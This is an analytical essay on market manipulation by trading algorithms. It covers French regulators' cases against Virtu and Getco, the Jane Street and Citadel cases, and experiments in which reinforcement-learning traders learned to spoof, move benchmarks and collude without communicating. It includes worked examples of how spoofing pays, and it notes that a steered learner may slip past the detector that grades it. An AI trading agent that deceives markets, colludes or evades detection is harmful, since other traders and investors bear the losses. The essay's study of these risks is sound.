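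The lawyer Jean-Philippe Pons-Henry disagreed with the AMF about what the orders meant. In *Manipulation et absence d’intentionnalité* (2017), he distinguished Soap sharply from earlier layering cases. He argued that the firm really wanted to buy or sell when it placed Soap's orders, and was not using them to fill the book artificially and set off a wave of buying or selling.

The comparison with Coscia supports this reading. Coscia did not want his decoy orders filled, whereas Soap placed only one kind of order, and those orders were meant to be filled. Coscia's scheme also depended on other traders reacting to the imbalance in the order book, while Soap would have earned its cent even if they had all ignored it.

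People at Madison Tyler wrote the instruction to cancel and knew that it would operate constantly. But as far as the AMF's findings show, nobody specified the misleading picture that the cancellations produced. It would be harder to call that picture a by-product if the staff had realized that the confusion slowed their competitors and had kept Soap's constant cancellations for that reason, as Athena's managers kept their last-second bursts large. The AMF cited no message showing that they had.

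### The penalty that Euronext waived

Euronext did have a rule directly relevant to Soap's behavior. It charged members a penalty on orders above a set number per trade. That threshold was ten in January 2008, and Euronext raised it to 30 and then to 100 by March 2009, as high-frequency firms and rival venues multiplied.

Most market law is hard to express as a number, but this rule was already numerical. A penalty for each surplus order gives a trading program an incentive to send fewer, for instance by quoting on fewer venues or ignoring small changes in the support order, even if the program has no definition of market abuse.

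Euronext removed that reason by exempting Madison Tyler from the penalty from 1 March 2009 to 30 June 2010. By the firm's count, it sent 146 orders per trade during the weeks the AMF examined. (The figure of 251 in the table is higher because it includes changes and cancellations.) The AMF estimated that the exemption saved the firm €19.16 million over the sixteen months, or about €1.2 million a month. Soap and its variants earned roughly €500,000 a month in the 27 shares. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same shares, but it agrees with Euronext's statement to the AMF that the firm could not have run its strategy without the exemption, because the penalties would have made it pointless.

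Euronext's market integrity staff had reviewed the firm's conduct in January 2009. They noted that exceeding the permitted ratio could disrupt the market, but found no breach because, on the days they checked, the firm was within the limit of 30 then in force. The letter granting the exemption is dated 28 February.

The exchange said the exemption belonged to a pilot programme for algorithmic traders. The AMF found no document describing the programme, its conditions or members' obligations, only the letters that granted and withdrew the exemption. Two other members later received an unlimited exemption for at most four months, starting no earlier than April 2010. Other traders did not know about Madison Tyler's exemption. Euronext had announced in December 2008 that no designated liquidity provider would operate in its 100 most traded shares, which included the 27 shares, unless Euronext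 said so publicly. The AMF fined Euronext €5 million for failing to act neutrally and impartially.

It also held that the fee exemption did not excuse the firm, because Euronext's rules separately prohibited members from sending excessive messages that could prevent orderly trading.

Euronext (2015) called the decision "particularly open to dispute, totally disproportionate and completely anachronistic", and said it would appeal. In July 2016 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected Euronext's first argument, a constitutional objection that the law on exchanges' conflicts of interest was too vague to justify a penalty (Daigre, *Droit financier et boursier*, 2016). That ruling did not decide the rest of the appeal. Virtu also appealed, and its case was still pending when Pons-Henry wrote in mid-2017.

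### Getco's flickering orders

Seven months after the Virtu decision, the AMF fined another high-frequency firm, Getco Europe, for orders that looked even more suspicious. Getco was a market maker whose programs moved their quotes whenever their estimate of a share's value changed.

The AMF accused it of sending 21.3 million "flickering" orders in seven shares on Euronext Paris between January 2010 and October 2012. These orders appeared and vanished, or switched between two prices, up to a hundred times a second. Some sequences lasted six minutes.

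The AMF's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions à l’égard de la société Getco* attributes most of them to a programming error. The program left out small holdings from earlier trades when it calculated how large an order it could send, but included them when it checked its risk afterwards. Suppose the limit is 1,000 shares and the program already owns five. It sends an order to buy 1,000. The risk check then finds a possible holding of 1,005 and cancels the order. Since the program's holdings haven't changed, it sends the same order again.

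The loop was a software fault that nobody wanted, and it earned Getco nothing. Each new order went to the back of the queue, which made it less likely to trade. Thakkar's program for Sarao had sent orders to the back of the queue on purpose, so a similar pattern in the order book can come from a deliberate feature or an arithmetic mistake.

Getco argued that it had never programmed its models to cancel orders as soon as they entered the book. The AMF agreed that Getco had not set out to produce flickering orders, but still upheld the charge of misleading signals. The orders reflected no real interest in trading, they made the best prices and quantities unstable, and other traders could not tell that a single firm's models were stuck in a loop. The investigators had written of the program's "intention" but questioned whether the word can apply to an algorithm.

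Getco's orders were misleading enough to count as manipulation, but a second charge, of using fictitious devices, failed because the law had changed. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which had come into force five days before the decision, required an actual or likely influence on the price for this form of manipulation. The older French rule had not, and the accused was entitled to the milder of the two. The AMF found no evidence in the file that the flickering had influenced prices or was likely to.

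The AMF fined Getco €400,000, less than a tenth of Virtu's fine, and Getco did not appeal. Pons-Henry thinks the AMF probably took the absence of intent into account. Getco could still have acted faster. It discovered the malfunction in August 2011, soon after the investigation began, but the flickering continued until October 2012.

People wrote the rules that Soap followed, and Getco's traders built and adjusted their own models. The AMF did not attribute the conduct in either case to an algorithm that had learned it, so the French fines were not penalties for learned violations.

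### When real trades move the price

A program's aim is harder to establish when the program moves the price by buying and selling, as Athena's did, than when it does so only by posting orders.

In January 2023 South Korea's Financial Services Commission fined the US firm Citadel Securities 11.88 billion won, then about $9.7 million, over high-frequency trading in 2017 and 2018. The regulator said the firm had distorted share prices by filling gaps between the bids in the order book and by using immediate-or-cancel orders, which trade at once with whatever is available and cancel the rest. The charge, disturbing market order, does not require a manipulative purpose, so the finding leaves open whether the algorithm was meant to move prices or did so as a side effect of fast trading.

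India's securities regulator, SEBI, made a much larger accusation against another US firm, Jane Street, in an interim order of July 2025. It concerned days when share index options expired, chiefly options on the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI alleged that on some of those days Jane Street bought bank shares and futures heavily in the morning, which pushed the index up, while building a much bigger position in options that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day it allegedly sold the shares and futures, losing money on them but making far more on the options. On other days, according to SEBI, the firm traded heavily near the close to move the index in favor of its options. SEBI ordered it to hand over about 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million) in alleged unlawful gains.

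Jane Street described its trading as ordinary index arbitrage. When the index price implied by options is higher than the price of the underlying shares, a trader can sell the index through options and buy the shares, which narrows the gap. Buying the shares also pushes their price up, so a firm that does this on a large scale will move the index even if it doesn't want to.

In an arbitrage, the two positions should be roughly equal in size, because each protects the trader against losses on the other. On 17 January 2024, SEBI's main example, Jane Street's options position was more than seven times as large as its position in shares and futures. Most of the options position was therefore unmatched, and the firm stood to gain if the index fell. This counts against the arbitrage explanation, but it doesn't prove that Jane Street bought the shares in order to raise the index first, because a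 trader can do some arbitrage and also bet honestly that prices will fall.

The way the firm bought the shares would be better evidence of its purpose. An arbitrageur tries to buy cheaply and hide a large purchase, while a trader who wants the index to rise benefits from paying more. The instructions given to any execution algorithm would show which purpose it was built for, and the firm's reaction on days when it bought heavily but the index did not move would also help show its aim. SEBI relied mainly on the pattern of trades, which cannot show how much a program decided and how much a person did. Jane Street deposited the money in July 2025 and appealed that September.

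## Does a learning algorithm discover manipulation by itself?

In a simulated market, researchers can determine whether manipulation was designed or learned, which SEBI could not establish from Jane Street's trades. They write the program's objective, record every action, and can repeat the training with one thing changed. In at least two such experiments, a program whose only objective was profit manipulated the market. But the researchers also decided how the other simulated traders would react, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

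### How a program learns which orders pay

A designer sets up a reinforcement learning problem by specifying the states, the possible actions and the reward. The state is what the program can observe, such as how many shares it holds and which side of the order book has more volume.

Byrd used a common method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and then keeps choosing the best action it knows. After every action, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

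Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this rule, r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for any action a′ available in that state. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate η, also between 0 and 1, controls how far one experience shifts the old estimate. The part in brackets is the gap between the estimate based on the latest experience and the old estimate. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it must sometimes try others to learn whether they earn higher rewards.

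An order that loses money can still end up with a positive entry, as this example with invented numbers shows. The program holds shares and happens to post a large buy order. The message costs one cent, so r = −1. The order book is now buy-heavy, and the program already has an entry of 10 for selling in a buy-heavy book. If δ is 0.9, η is 0.5 and the old entry for the large order was 0, the new entry is 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0) = 4. The entry is positive, even though the order itself only lost a cent, because the order led to a state in which selling is profitable. If this keeps happening, the program will post a large buy order whenever it has shares to sell.

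The calculation has no term for what other traders believe. The program can learn to exploit their misreading of the order book without representing them as people who can be misled.

### When is spoofing the best strategy?

Cartea and colleagues worked out which strategy is best in a given market, assuming that a competent learner will end up with it. They did not train a program and watch what it did. The latest version of their model is in García Arenas's thesis.

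In the model, a market maker chooses an action at regular intervals, for example every half second. Her state has two parts. One is the volume imbalance of the order book, sorted into buy-heavy, neutral and sell-heavy. The other is her inventory q, the number of units she holds, which is negative if she has sold units that she must buy back. She can post a limit order for one unit on either side of the book, post a large limit order on either side and withdraw it before her next decision, trade one unit immediately with a market order, or do nothing. She maximizes

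E[ Σ δᵗ ( Yₜ − α · qₜ₊₁² ) ]

where Yₜ is the change in her wealth in step t and qₜ₊₁ is the inventory she is left with. The number α, which is greater than zero, measures her aversion to holding inventory. Because the penalty grows with the square of q, three units cost her nine times as much as one.

Suppose she holds one unit and wants to sell it. Placing a large buy order can help, although it might leave her with a second unit. The order adds to the buy side of the order book, other traders add buy orders, and by her next decision a sell order is more likely to fill. García Arenas defines manipulation as a large order that would move her inventory the wrong way, followed by a limit order that moves it the right way. Either order on its own is ordinary for a market maker.

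A sell order can be much more likely to fill when the order book is buy-heavy. In the Nasdaq data for April 2023, an Amazon sell order at the best ask had a 4.5% chance of filling within half a second when the book was sell-heavy and a 9.3% chance when it was buy-heavy. For Cisco, the chance rose from 0.4% to 2%.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A market maker holds one share. The best bid and ask are two cents apart, so she earns one cent relative to the midpoint whenever one of her limit orders fills, and loses one cent whenever she uses a market order. She makes two decisions, then must use market orders to sell anything she still holds. In a neutral book, a limit order at the best price has a 40% chance of filling before her next decision. In a buy-heavy book, a limit order to sell at the best price has an 80% chance.

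If she trades honestly, she posts a sell order and reposts it once if it does not fill. One of the two attempts succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 and earns her a cent. Otherwise she has to sell at a loss of a cent. Her expected gain from trading is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 cents.

Alternatively, she first posts a large buy order, which tilts the book, and then posts her sell order.

- With probability 0.6, nobody trades against the large order. Her sale then fills with probability 0.8, for an expected gain of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 cents.
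- With probability 0.4, somebody sells her one share. She earns a cent on that purchase but now has two shares to get rid of and one sell order. She either sells one at a gain and one at a loss (probability 0.8), or sells both at a loss (probability 0.2). Her expected gain is 1 + 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 cents, the same as before.

The inventory penalty is α for each step that leaves her with one share and 4α for each step that leaves her with two.

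| | Expected trading gain (cents) | Expected inventory penalty | Total if α = 0.05 | Total if α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sale | 0.28 | 0.96α | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Sale after a large buy order | 0.60 | 2.96α | 0.45 | −0.14 |

The large buy order is worth posting if α is below 0.16 cents. Most of its extra penalty comes from the chance of ending up with two shares, so a market maker who tolerates inventory risk loses little if the order fills by accident, and is therefore more likely to manipulate.

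García Arenas proves in general that, for a market maker with stock to sell, a manipulative strategy is never the best one when α is above a certain level. That level falls as the gap between the bid and the ask narrows. When the gap is zero, manipulation is not profitable, because a limit order then has no advantage over a market order. García Arenas notes that α has to be several orders of magnitude smaller than the gap for anyone to be willing to make markets, so α in real markets is likely to be below this level more often than one might hope.

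### Testing the model on Nasdaq

Anyone with order book data can check the model's conditions. The two main ones are that a sell order is more likely to fill than a buy order when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. If a large order can also tilt the book, the best strategy involves manipulation for some range of α.

*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) reported that Apple, Amazon and Intel met these conditions, and a stricter third one, at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. The fill rates that García Arenas published for Cisco, Microsoft and Tesla also satisfy the two main conditions. But the advantage varies a lot. A Microsoft sell order had a 56% chance of filling within five seconds in a sell-heavy book and 63% in a buy-heavy one, so tilting the book would have helped only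 slightly.

The theorem shows that, for some values of α, a learner that finds the best strategy will manipulate. It does not show whether a particular program will find that strategy in a reasonable time, so it is easy to read too much into the phrase "will learn to manipulate", which appears in several versions of this work. The model also assumes that a large order shifts the book and that other traders then behave as they do when the book is genuinely tilted. In the main 2023 model, a large order always tilts the book. In an extension in the same paper and in García Arenas's later version, it only has to raise the chance of a tilt, but the Nasdaq data still cannot isolate how traders respond to a fake tilt.

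Some of the manipulative orders are not spoofs. The market maker also earns money when her large order fills, so she may hope that it does, because she can then buy a unit cheaply and resell it in the order book she has just tilted. In their 2023 calculations for Amazon at five-second intervals, Cartea and colleagues plotted the case where she holds two units in a sell-heavy book. Whenever manipulation was her best strategy in that case, she preferred the large order to fill. For Cisco, her preference depended on α. An order that a trader would be happy to see filled does not fit the US definition of spoofing well, because the trader has no settled intent to cancel it first. The later versions therefore use the term "quote-based manipulation" and treat spoofing as a special case.

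García Arenas points out that in the model at most one unit of a large order can trade, so a filled large order pays exactly what a small one would. The market maker's only reason to choose the large order is therefore its effect on the book. Within the model, this convincingly answers the objection that a market maker who is glad to buy and quickly resell is simply making markets.

In a real market, however, a large order can trade in full, which makes it also a genuine offer to buy more. The model still produced manipulation when it was extended to let several units fill, as did extensions with a fixed end to trading and with a trend in the share's value. Two market makers using such algorithms can also end up with algorithms that learn to coordinate.

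### A trader that learned to spoof

Byrd did train a program, using a simulated market. The market had 500 traders who bid at random around a private estimate of the share's value, 500 who traded whenever the price strayed from their own estimate, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. It also had one place for the trader under study.

Byrd first put two fixed strategies in that place to confirm that both honest trading and spoofing could make money. He then tried two Q-learning traders with the same objective, trading profit minus a small cost per message. The restricted learner could buy immediately, sell, or do nothing. The unrestricted learner could also post buy orders slightly below the current price, cancel them, and replace them when the market moved. Each learner trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd then measured its results over ten more.

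To judge whether a trader was spoofing, he used a recognizer, a neural network that takes twenty consecutive order messages as input and outputs a score from 0 to 1. He had trained and tested it on about 2.6 million such sequences, 3.2% of which came from a hand-coded spoofer. The last two rows of the table show learners that he used this recognizer to steer away from spoofing.

| Trader under study | Its average daily profit | Average recognizer score | Average daily result for each of nine order-book traders |
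|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed strategy | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Spoofing fixed strategy | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Restricted learner | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with reranked actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The unrestricted learner earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one, and its orders produced much the same recognizer output as the coded spoofer's. Nobody had programmed it to spoof, so this is a learned violation in the terms used here, and the clearest one in the literature.

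The losers were the traders who read the order book. (The table leaves out one of the ten, the trader closest to the exchange, who lost $214,718 a day.) Multiplying Byrd's averages by the number of traders of each type shows that the ten together lost about $7 million a day. The learner kept less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book, probably because the misled traders bought at inflated prices from whoever happened to be selling. Byrd suggests that the order-book traders had been exploiting the thousand and no longer could, but that can explain only a little of the gain, because the order-book traders made almost nothing in the honest market. A decoy can thus do far more damage than the manipulator's profit would suggest.

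Spoofing was also risky for the learner. It had occasional catastrophic losses, probably on days when other traders filled its decoys.

### How much did the learner find by itself?

The learner had more help than Byrd's phrase "independently discovers" might suggest. One of its available actions refreshed unfilled buy orders when the market moved, which is exactly what the coded spoofer did with its decoys. Byrd also chose the size of those orders, which greatly affected profit. Average daily profit was $23,644 with orders of 750 shares and $120,997 with orders of 1,500. The learner itself found the sequence of buying, posting more buy orders, selling into the rise and then cancelling.

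The recognizer's task was also easy because none of the lawful traders in the simulation was a market maker or an arbitrageur like Madison Tyler, whose program constantly cancelled orders for other reasons. The recognizer reached almost perfect accuracy using only whether each message was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or selling side, and the first of these was nearly enough alone. In a market full of such firms, a recognizer of this kind might flag many lawful traders. The evidence that the learner was spoofing comes as much from its profits as from the recognizer's score. Like the coded spoofer's gains, the learner's coincided with huge losses that fell only on traders who read the order book.

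### Steering the learner away

Byrd used the recognizer in two ways. In the first, he reduced the reward for closing a profitable position according to how suspicious the preceding orders looked:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

Θ is the recognizer's score for the last twenty messages. A profit of $100 counts in full if Θ is 0 and as $10 if Θ is 0.9. In the second, he left the reward unchanged and changed how the program selected actions. Before each choice, the recognizer scored the history that each possible action would create, and the program became less likely to pick a profitable action that would complete a suspicious sequence.

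Both methods lowered the score from 0.755 to below 0.08. The steered learners still made around $20,000 a day, about 40 to 50 times as much as the honest traders. Byrd concludes that the steered learners stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

The last column of the table gives reason for doubt. With a steered learner in the market, each of the nine order-book traders still lost about $85,000 a day, roughly fifty times as much as with an honest one, and the traders who ignored the book still gained. The pattern of winners and losers was the same as under spoofing, at about a ninth of the size. The steered learners may have spoofed less often, or they may have found misleading sequences that the recognizer did not catch. It is impossible to tell which from the scores, because the same recognizer was used both to steer the training and to grade the result. A second recognizer, not used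 in training, would have been a better test.

Byrd acknowledges part of the problem, writing that the guidance can only inhibit behavior it recognizes, and he recommends using several detectors together. His experiment shows that a designer can put something resembling a market rule into the objective and that this removes most of the harm, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm then followed the rule.

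A cruder remedy is to remove the algorithm's ability to cancel orders, as with the restricted learner. This worked perfectly in the simulation, but market makers could not use it because they have to withdraw their quotes whenever the price moves.

### Would other traders fall for it?

A learning algorithm can discover spoofing only if other traders react to its orders, and Byrd programmed ten traders in his simulated market to do so. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) distinguishes a manipulation mechanism that a model assumes from one that an agent learns. By that standard, Byrd's algorithm had to learn from experience that its orders moved the market, while Cartea and colleagues built that effect into their model.

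Real traders do read the order book, as the AFM's survey and Coscia's profits showed. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) start from the same premise on cryptocurrency exchanges and train a network to predict price moves from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price. But real traders can also learn to distrust large orders. Byrd's order-book traders lost money day after day without changing their method, and a real firm would not tolerate that for long.

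The amount of honest trading also matters. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (2024), Gu, Wang and colleagues simulated a market with 24 ordinary traders, a market maker and a spoofer. Half of the ordinary traders ignored the order book, while the others used recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid at a given price would succeed. On each visit, the spoofer posted an order to buy 200 units just below the best bid and an order to sell one unit. When the buy order went unfilled, the traders who studied the book inferred that low bids fail, so they bid higher, and the spoofer sold to them.

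Gu and colleagues then varied how close the market maker's orders were to the asset's value and to each other. Plentiful honest sell orders hurt the spoofer because other traders could see that low bids might still succeed, and because those orders undercut the spoofer's own sale. In the most liquid of nine markets, the best price for that sale was only 10 price steps above the estimated value, compared with 140 in the least liquid. Spoofers made a profit in all nine markets, but far less in the liquid ones, where some of the profit may have come from ordinary selling. A spoofer that could revise its orders about three times as often earned 34.5% more in the most liquid market and 12.6% more in the least liquid.

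This experiment tests whether spoofing is profitable. It cannot show whether a program would discover spoofing, because every strategy that Gu and colleagues tested included the 200-unit order, and their reinforcement learner chose only the price of the sale.

An early model by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, which described spoofing as a reinforcement learning problem in 2015, found instead that liquidity favors spoofing because trades happen faster, according to Gu and colleagues. Both effects are plausible, because a spoofer needs enough trading for the small order to fill quickly, but not so many honest orders that the decoy goes unnoticed. Studies of real spoofing also differ. In García Arenas's summary, spoofers on the Korea Exchange preferred smaller companies with volatile shares, while those on the Taiwan Futures Exchange preferred heavily traded products.

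*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, draws the bolder conclusion from this literature that spoofing by trading agents, "inadvertent or otherwise", arises often. The word "otherwise" extends the claim to intentional spoofing. In one of the studies behind the claim, Wang and Wellman trained a program to disguise spoofing as market making, so the spoofing was there from the start. Only experiments like Byrd's, in which the program could have made money honestly, bear on whether manipulation emerges without a designer.

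### Where the learner gets its experience

How a firm trains its program may matter more than which learning method it uses. The cheapest way to train it is to replay old market data. In a replay, the other traders do what they did on the day whatever the program does, so its large buy orders attract no other buyers and it can't discover manipulation. It could still learn that sell orders fill more often when the order book is heavy with buy orders, and lawfully wait for that to happen.

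A program can learn to create the tilt only if its training market responds to its orders. This happens in a simulator with reactive traders, such as Byrd's, or in the real market if the program keeps learning after the firm deploys it. A firm that builds a more realistic simulator, perhaps to check that its program is safe, therefore also gives the program a better place to learn manipulation.

Learning in the real market would be slow, but perhaps not prohibitively so. Based on the half-second figures for Cisco, a sell order would fill about twice in 500 attempts in a sell-heavy book and about ten times in a buy-heavy one. A program that counted fills could detect this difference within minutes. Profit is a much noisier signal because the price also moves for many other reasons, so a program that learned from profit alone would need many more attempts. Each attempt would put a large order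 at risk and leave a record with the exchange.

### Moving a price that something else depends on

Some manipulation works even if no one misreads the order book. Athena moved the closing price with real purchases, and gained because it had shares to sell at that price. A learning program could have the same incentive whenever its owner holds something whose value depends on a benchmark, meaning a published price or average used to settle contracts.

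Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm owns a contract that pays $1,000 for every cent by which a share's average price for the day exceeds $10. The firm's trading program can raise the average by one cent by overpaying for shares, which costs $100. If the firm rewards the program only for its trading in the shares, the program receives −100 and learns to stop overpaying. If the firm rewards it for the change in the value of everything the firm owns, the program receives +900 and learns to overpay again.

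Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman ran an experiment of this kind in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023). In their simulated market, one trader had outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from trades in that market. The other traders had no stake in the benchmark. When trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table of Q-values, the trader with outside holdings learned to move the benchmark. It gave up some trading profit but gained more than that on its holdings. Gu and colleagues cite the result to illustrate that such agents can find manipulative practices when profit is their only goal.

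This route to a learned violation is arguably the more worrying one for real firms. The program only has to learn that its own purchases raise a price, which is true in every market, and have an objective that counts the holdings. It does not have to learn a sequence of deceptive orders or find traders who will fall for them. A firm could leave the holdings out of the objective, but a program that protects the firm against losses on a contract has to take that contract into account.

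## Can several learning algorithms collude without communicating?

When several traders know that an asset is about to gain value, each one's buying raises the price for the others and reduces their profits, so they would all earn more if each bought less. Human traders generally have to talk to each other to arrange this. In a simulated market, learning algorithms reached a similar arrangement without communicating. Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion and whether it would happen in a real market.

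### Why holding back pays

Suppose two traders learn that an asset priced at $100 will pay out $112 at the end of the day. Each unit either trader buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys 3 units, the price rises to $106, and each earns $6 per unit, or $18 in total. The table gives the profits if each can buy either 3 or 4 units.

| | Bob buys 3 | Bob buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
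| Ann buys 3 | Ann $18, Bob $18 | Ann $15, Bob $20 |
| Ann buys 4 | Ann $20, Bob $15 | Ann $16, Bob $16 |

On any single day, Ann does better by buying 4 units whatever Bob does. She earns $20 rather than $18 if he buys 3, and $16 rather than $15 if he buys 4. The same is true for Bob, so both buy 4 and earn $16 each. This is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, in which neither trader can gain by changing only their own order. In a cartel, each would buy 3 and earn $18, which is the largest combined profit.

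If Ann and Bob meet every day, the temptation to cheat is easier to resist. Ann gains an extra $2 on the day she cheats. If Bob then switches to 4 units, they each earn $16, so Ann earns $2 less each day he retaliates. Two days of retaliation make cheating a loss.

But Bob sees only the price, not Ann's order, and other traders also move the price. A price of $107 could mean that Ann bought 4 units, or that she bought 3 and another trader bought 1.

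### A market with two learners

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this problem in a simulated market. In each period, traders buy and sell a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, which then pays out its value. A few speculators know the value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price is below the asset's long-run average value. A market maker sets the price, trying to keep her inventory small and the price close to the value she infers from the total order flow.

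Let v be the asset's value, v̄ its long-run average, λ the amount by which one unit moves the price, and I the number of speculators. The two benchmark orders for each speculator are

competitive order = (v − v̄) / ((I + 1) λ)

cartel order = (v − v̄) / (2 I λ)

With two speculators, a gap of $12 and a price impact of $1, these are the 4 and 3 units in the table. Dou and colleagues then scored the speculators' average profit π on a scale between the two benchmarks:

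Δ = (π − π_competitive) / (π_cartel − π_competitive)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel.

In the main experiments, two Q-learning programs replaced the speculators, using the same update rule as Byrd's trader. Each program observed the current value and the previous period's value and price, chose among 15 order sizes, and received its own trading profit as the reward. It had no information about who else was trading. For every setting, Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

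When there was little noise and many investors ignored the news, the average score was about 0.75, and the programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the example with Ann and Bob, a score of 0.75 would mean $17.50 each instead of $16. Each program earned about 54 units of money per period, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108. Across the experiments, higher scores came with lower liquidity and prices that revealed less about the asset's value.

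### Punishment through the price

With little noise, the previous price shows fairly reliably how heavily the other program traded, and the two programs ended up using it as a trigger. Both placed small orders after a moderate price move, but after a move that was large relative to the news, they placed large orders for a period or two before returning to small ones. The large orders reduced both programs' profits. Economists had described such strategies in the 1980s as a way for firms to sustain a cartel when they can't observe each other directly.

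The programs arrived at this behavior through trial and error, not reasoning. Early in training they chose mostly at random, and large orders did well against a rival that was also choosing at random, so the entries for large orders in each program's table rose. As random choices became rarer, the two programs began placing large orders against each other, which lowered both their profits and those entries. Eventually, the entries for large orders fell below those for small orders, but only for the period after a moderate price move. Both programs then placed small orders in that situation, which kept price moves moderate, so they kept returning to it and the entries for small orders climbed. After a large price move, a large order still had the highest entry, and this leftover part of the table produced the "punishment."

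Dou and colleagues tested the explanation by interfering with trained programs. When they forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period, it gained and its rival lost. In the next period, both traded heavily and earned less than usual. When the researchers disturbed the price directly, a very small disturbance had no effect on later orders, while medium and large ones produced responses of about the same size, as one would expect if the programs reacted only to disturbances above a threshold.

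In the most persuasive test, the programs could not observe the previous price, and the score fell to zero. This is good evidence that they needed the price to deter each other from breaking the collusion, and that the extra profit was not just an accident of the market's design.

### Collusion through bad luck

In a very noisy market, a program can infer little from the price about what the other program did. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily in this market, the other did not react, then or later. Yet profits were again well above the competitive level.

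They trace this to an asymmetry in how the programs learn from good and bad luck. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the noise traders happen to buy heavily. The price jumps and the program takes a big loss. The entry for that order falls sharply, so the program rarely tries it again and the entry has little chance of being corrected. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit and its entry for the order becomes too high. It then repeats the order, and the next few hundred results correct the entry.

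Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. It hurts large orders the most, so both programs tend to stop placing them, and each benefits from the other's excessive caution. Dou and colleagues call collusion through this learning bias "artificial stupidity" and collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence". When few investors ignored the news, they found only the first kind, whatever the level of noise, because prices revealed too little for a trigger to work.

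At intermediate noise, neither route works well. The price is too noisy to expose a rival's large order, but the losses from bad luck are small enough for further experimentation to correct, so a graph of the score against noise is U-shaped. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, says that the algorithms collude at low and high noise "but not in the middle". The original results are less clear-cut, because the average score dips in the middle but stays above zero.

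Giving future profit more weight raised the programs' score when they relied on the price trigger, because the threat of punishment then counted for more, but it had almost no effect when they relied on the learning bias. Under both routes, the score fell as the number of programs rose towards nine, although when there was little noise the decline began only at four programs.

### Algorithms that push a price too far

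Holding back is a fairly mild form of coordination. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), the same three economists gave the programs a planning module to anticipate how their current orders would affect their later opportunities. The market now also included investors who buy because a price has risen, and arbitrageurs who would normally trade against a mispricing but lacked the means to remove it.

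The programs learned to create bubbles together. With invented numbers, the sequence looks like this:

1. Good news raises a share's true value from $10.00 to $10.50.
2. The speculators buy heavily at the same time, paying $10.40 on average, and push the price to $10.80.
3. The trend-followers see the rise and buy too, which carries the price to $11.00.
4. The speculators sell to them gradually, at $10.75 on average, until the price is back at $10.50.

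The speculators make 35 cents a share. A trend-follower who bought at $10.90 holds a share worth $10.50. The same sequence works in reverse after bad news.

This is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price reaches $11.00, each speculator would rather sell immediately than wait for the others, and if they all expect this, none has a reason to help inflate the price. Punishment is also weak, because if one speculator drops out early, no large bubble forms and the others have little to take away from it. According to the paper, the planning programs overcame both problems with "compounded price-trigger rules", a more elaborate version of the trigger in the first experiment. Goldstein reports that the simpler programs, which only react to past results, did not produce this price path.

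The result is close to momentum ignition by a group. It resembles familiar market abuse much more closely than the case where two traders each buy 3 units instead of 4. It depends on an assumption similar to the one in Byrd's spoofing experiment. The bubbles are worth creating only if enough investors chase rising prices and keep doing so after they lose money. In the paper, the destabilizing strategies appear when this trend-following is strong.

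Cartea and colleagues found that two market makers can also end up with algorithms that coordinate their spoofing. Spoofing also works for a trader acting alone, whereas holding back is profitable only if the other traders do the same.

### Is a shared mistake collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the paper's use of the word "collusion". He counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages, and asks how there can be a secret agreement when Dou and colleagues deny any "agreement, communication, or intent" in their abstract. His objection is fair as a point about ordinary English and much of competition law. But Dou and colleagues openly define collusion by behavior. By their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would in competition while each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense,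 by trading more aggressively. Investors on the other side of these trades lose the same amount whether or not the traders had an agreement.

A more serious objection is that this definition is too broad. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simulated sellers learned to keep prices high, and checked whether the sellers punished any who undercut the others. If collusion requires such punishment, the price trigger counts and the learning bias may not, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive outcomes can come from too little exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. On their view, the programs in the noisy market have not finished learning.

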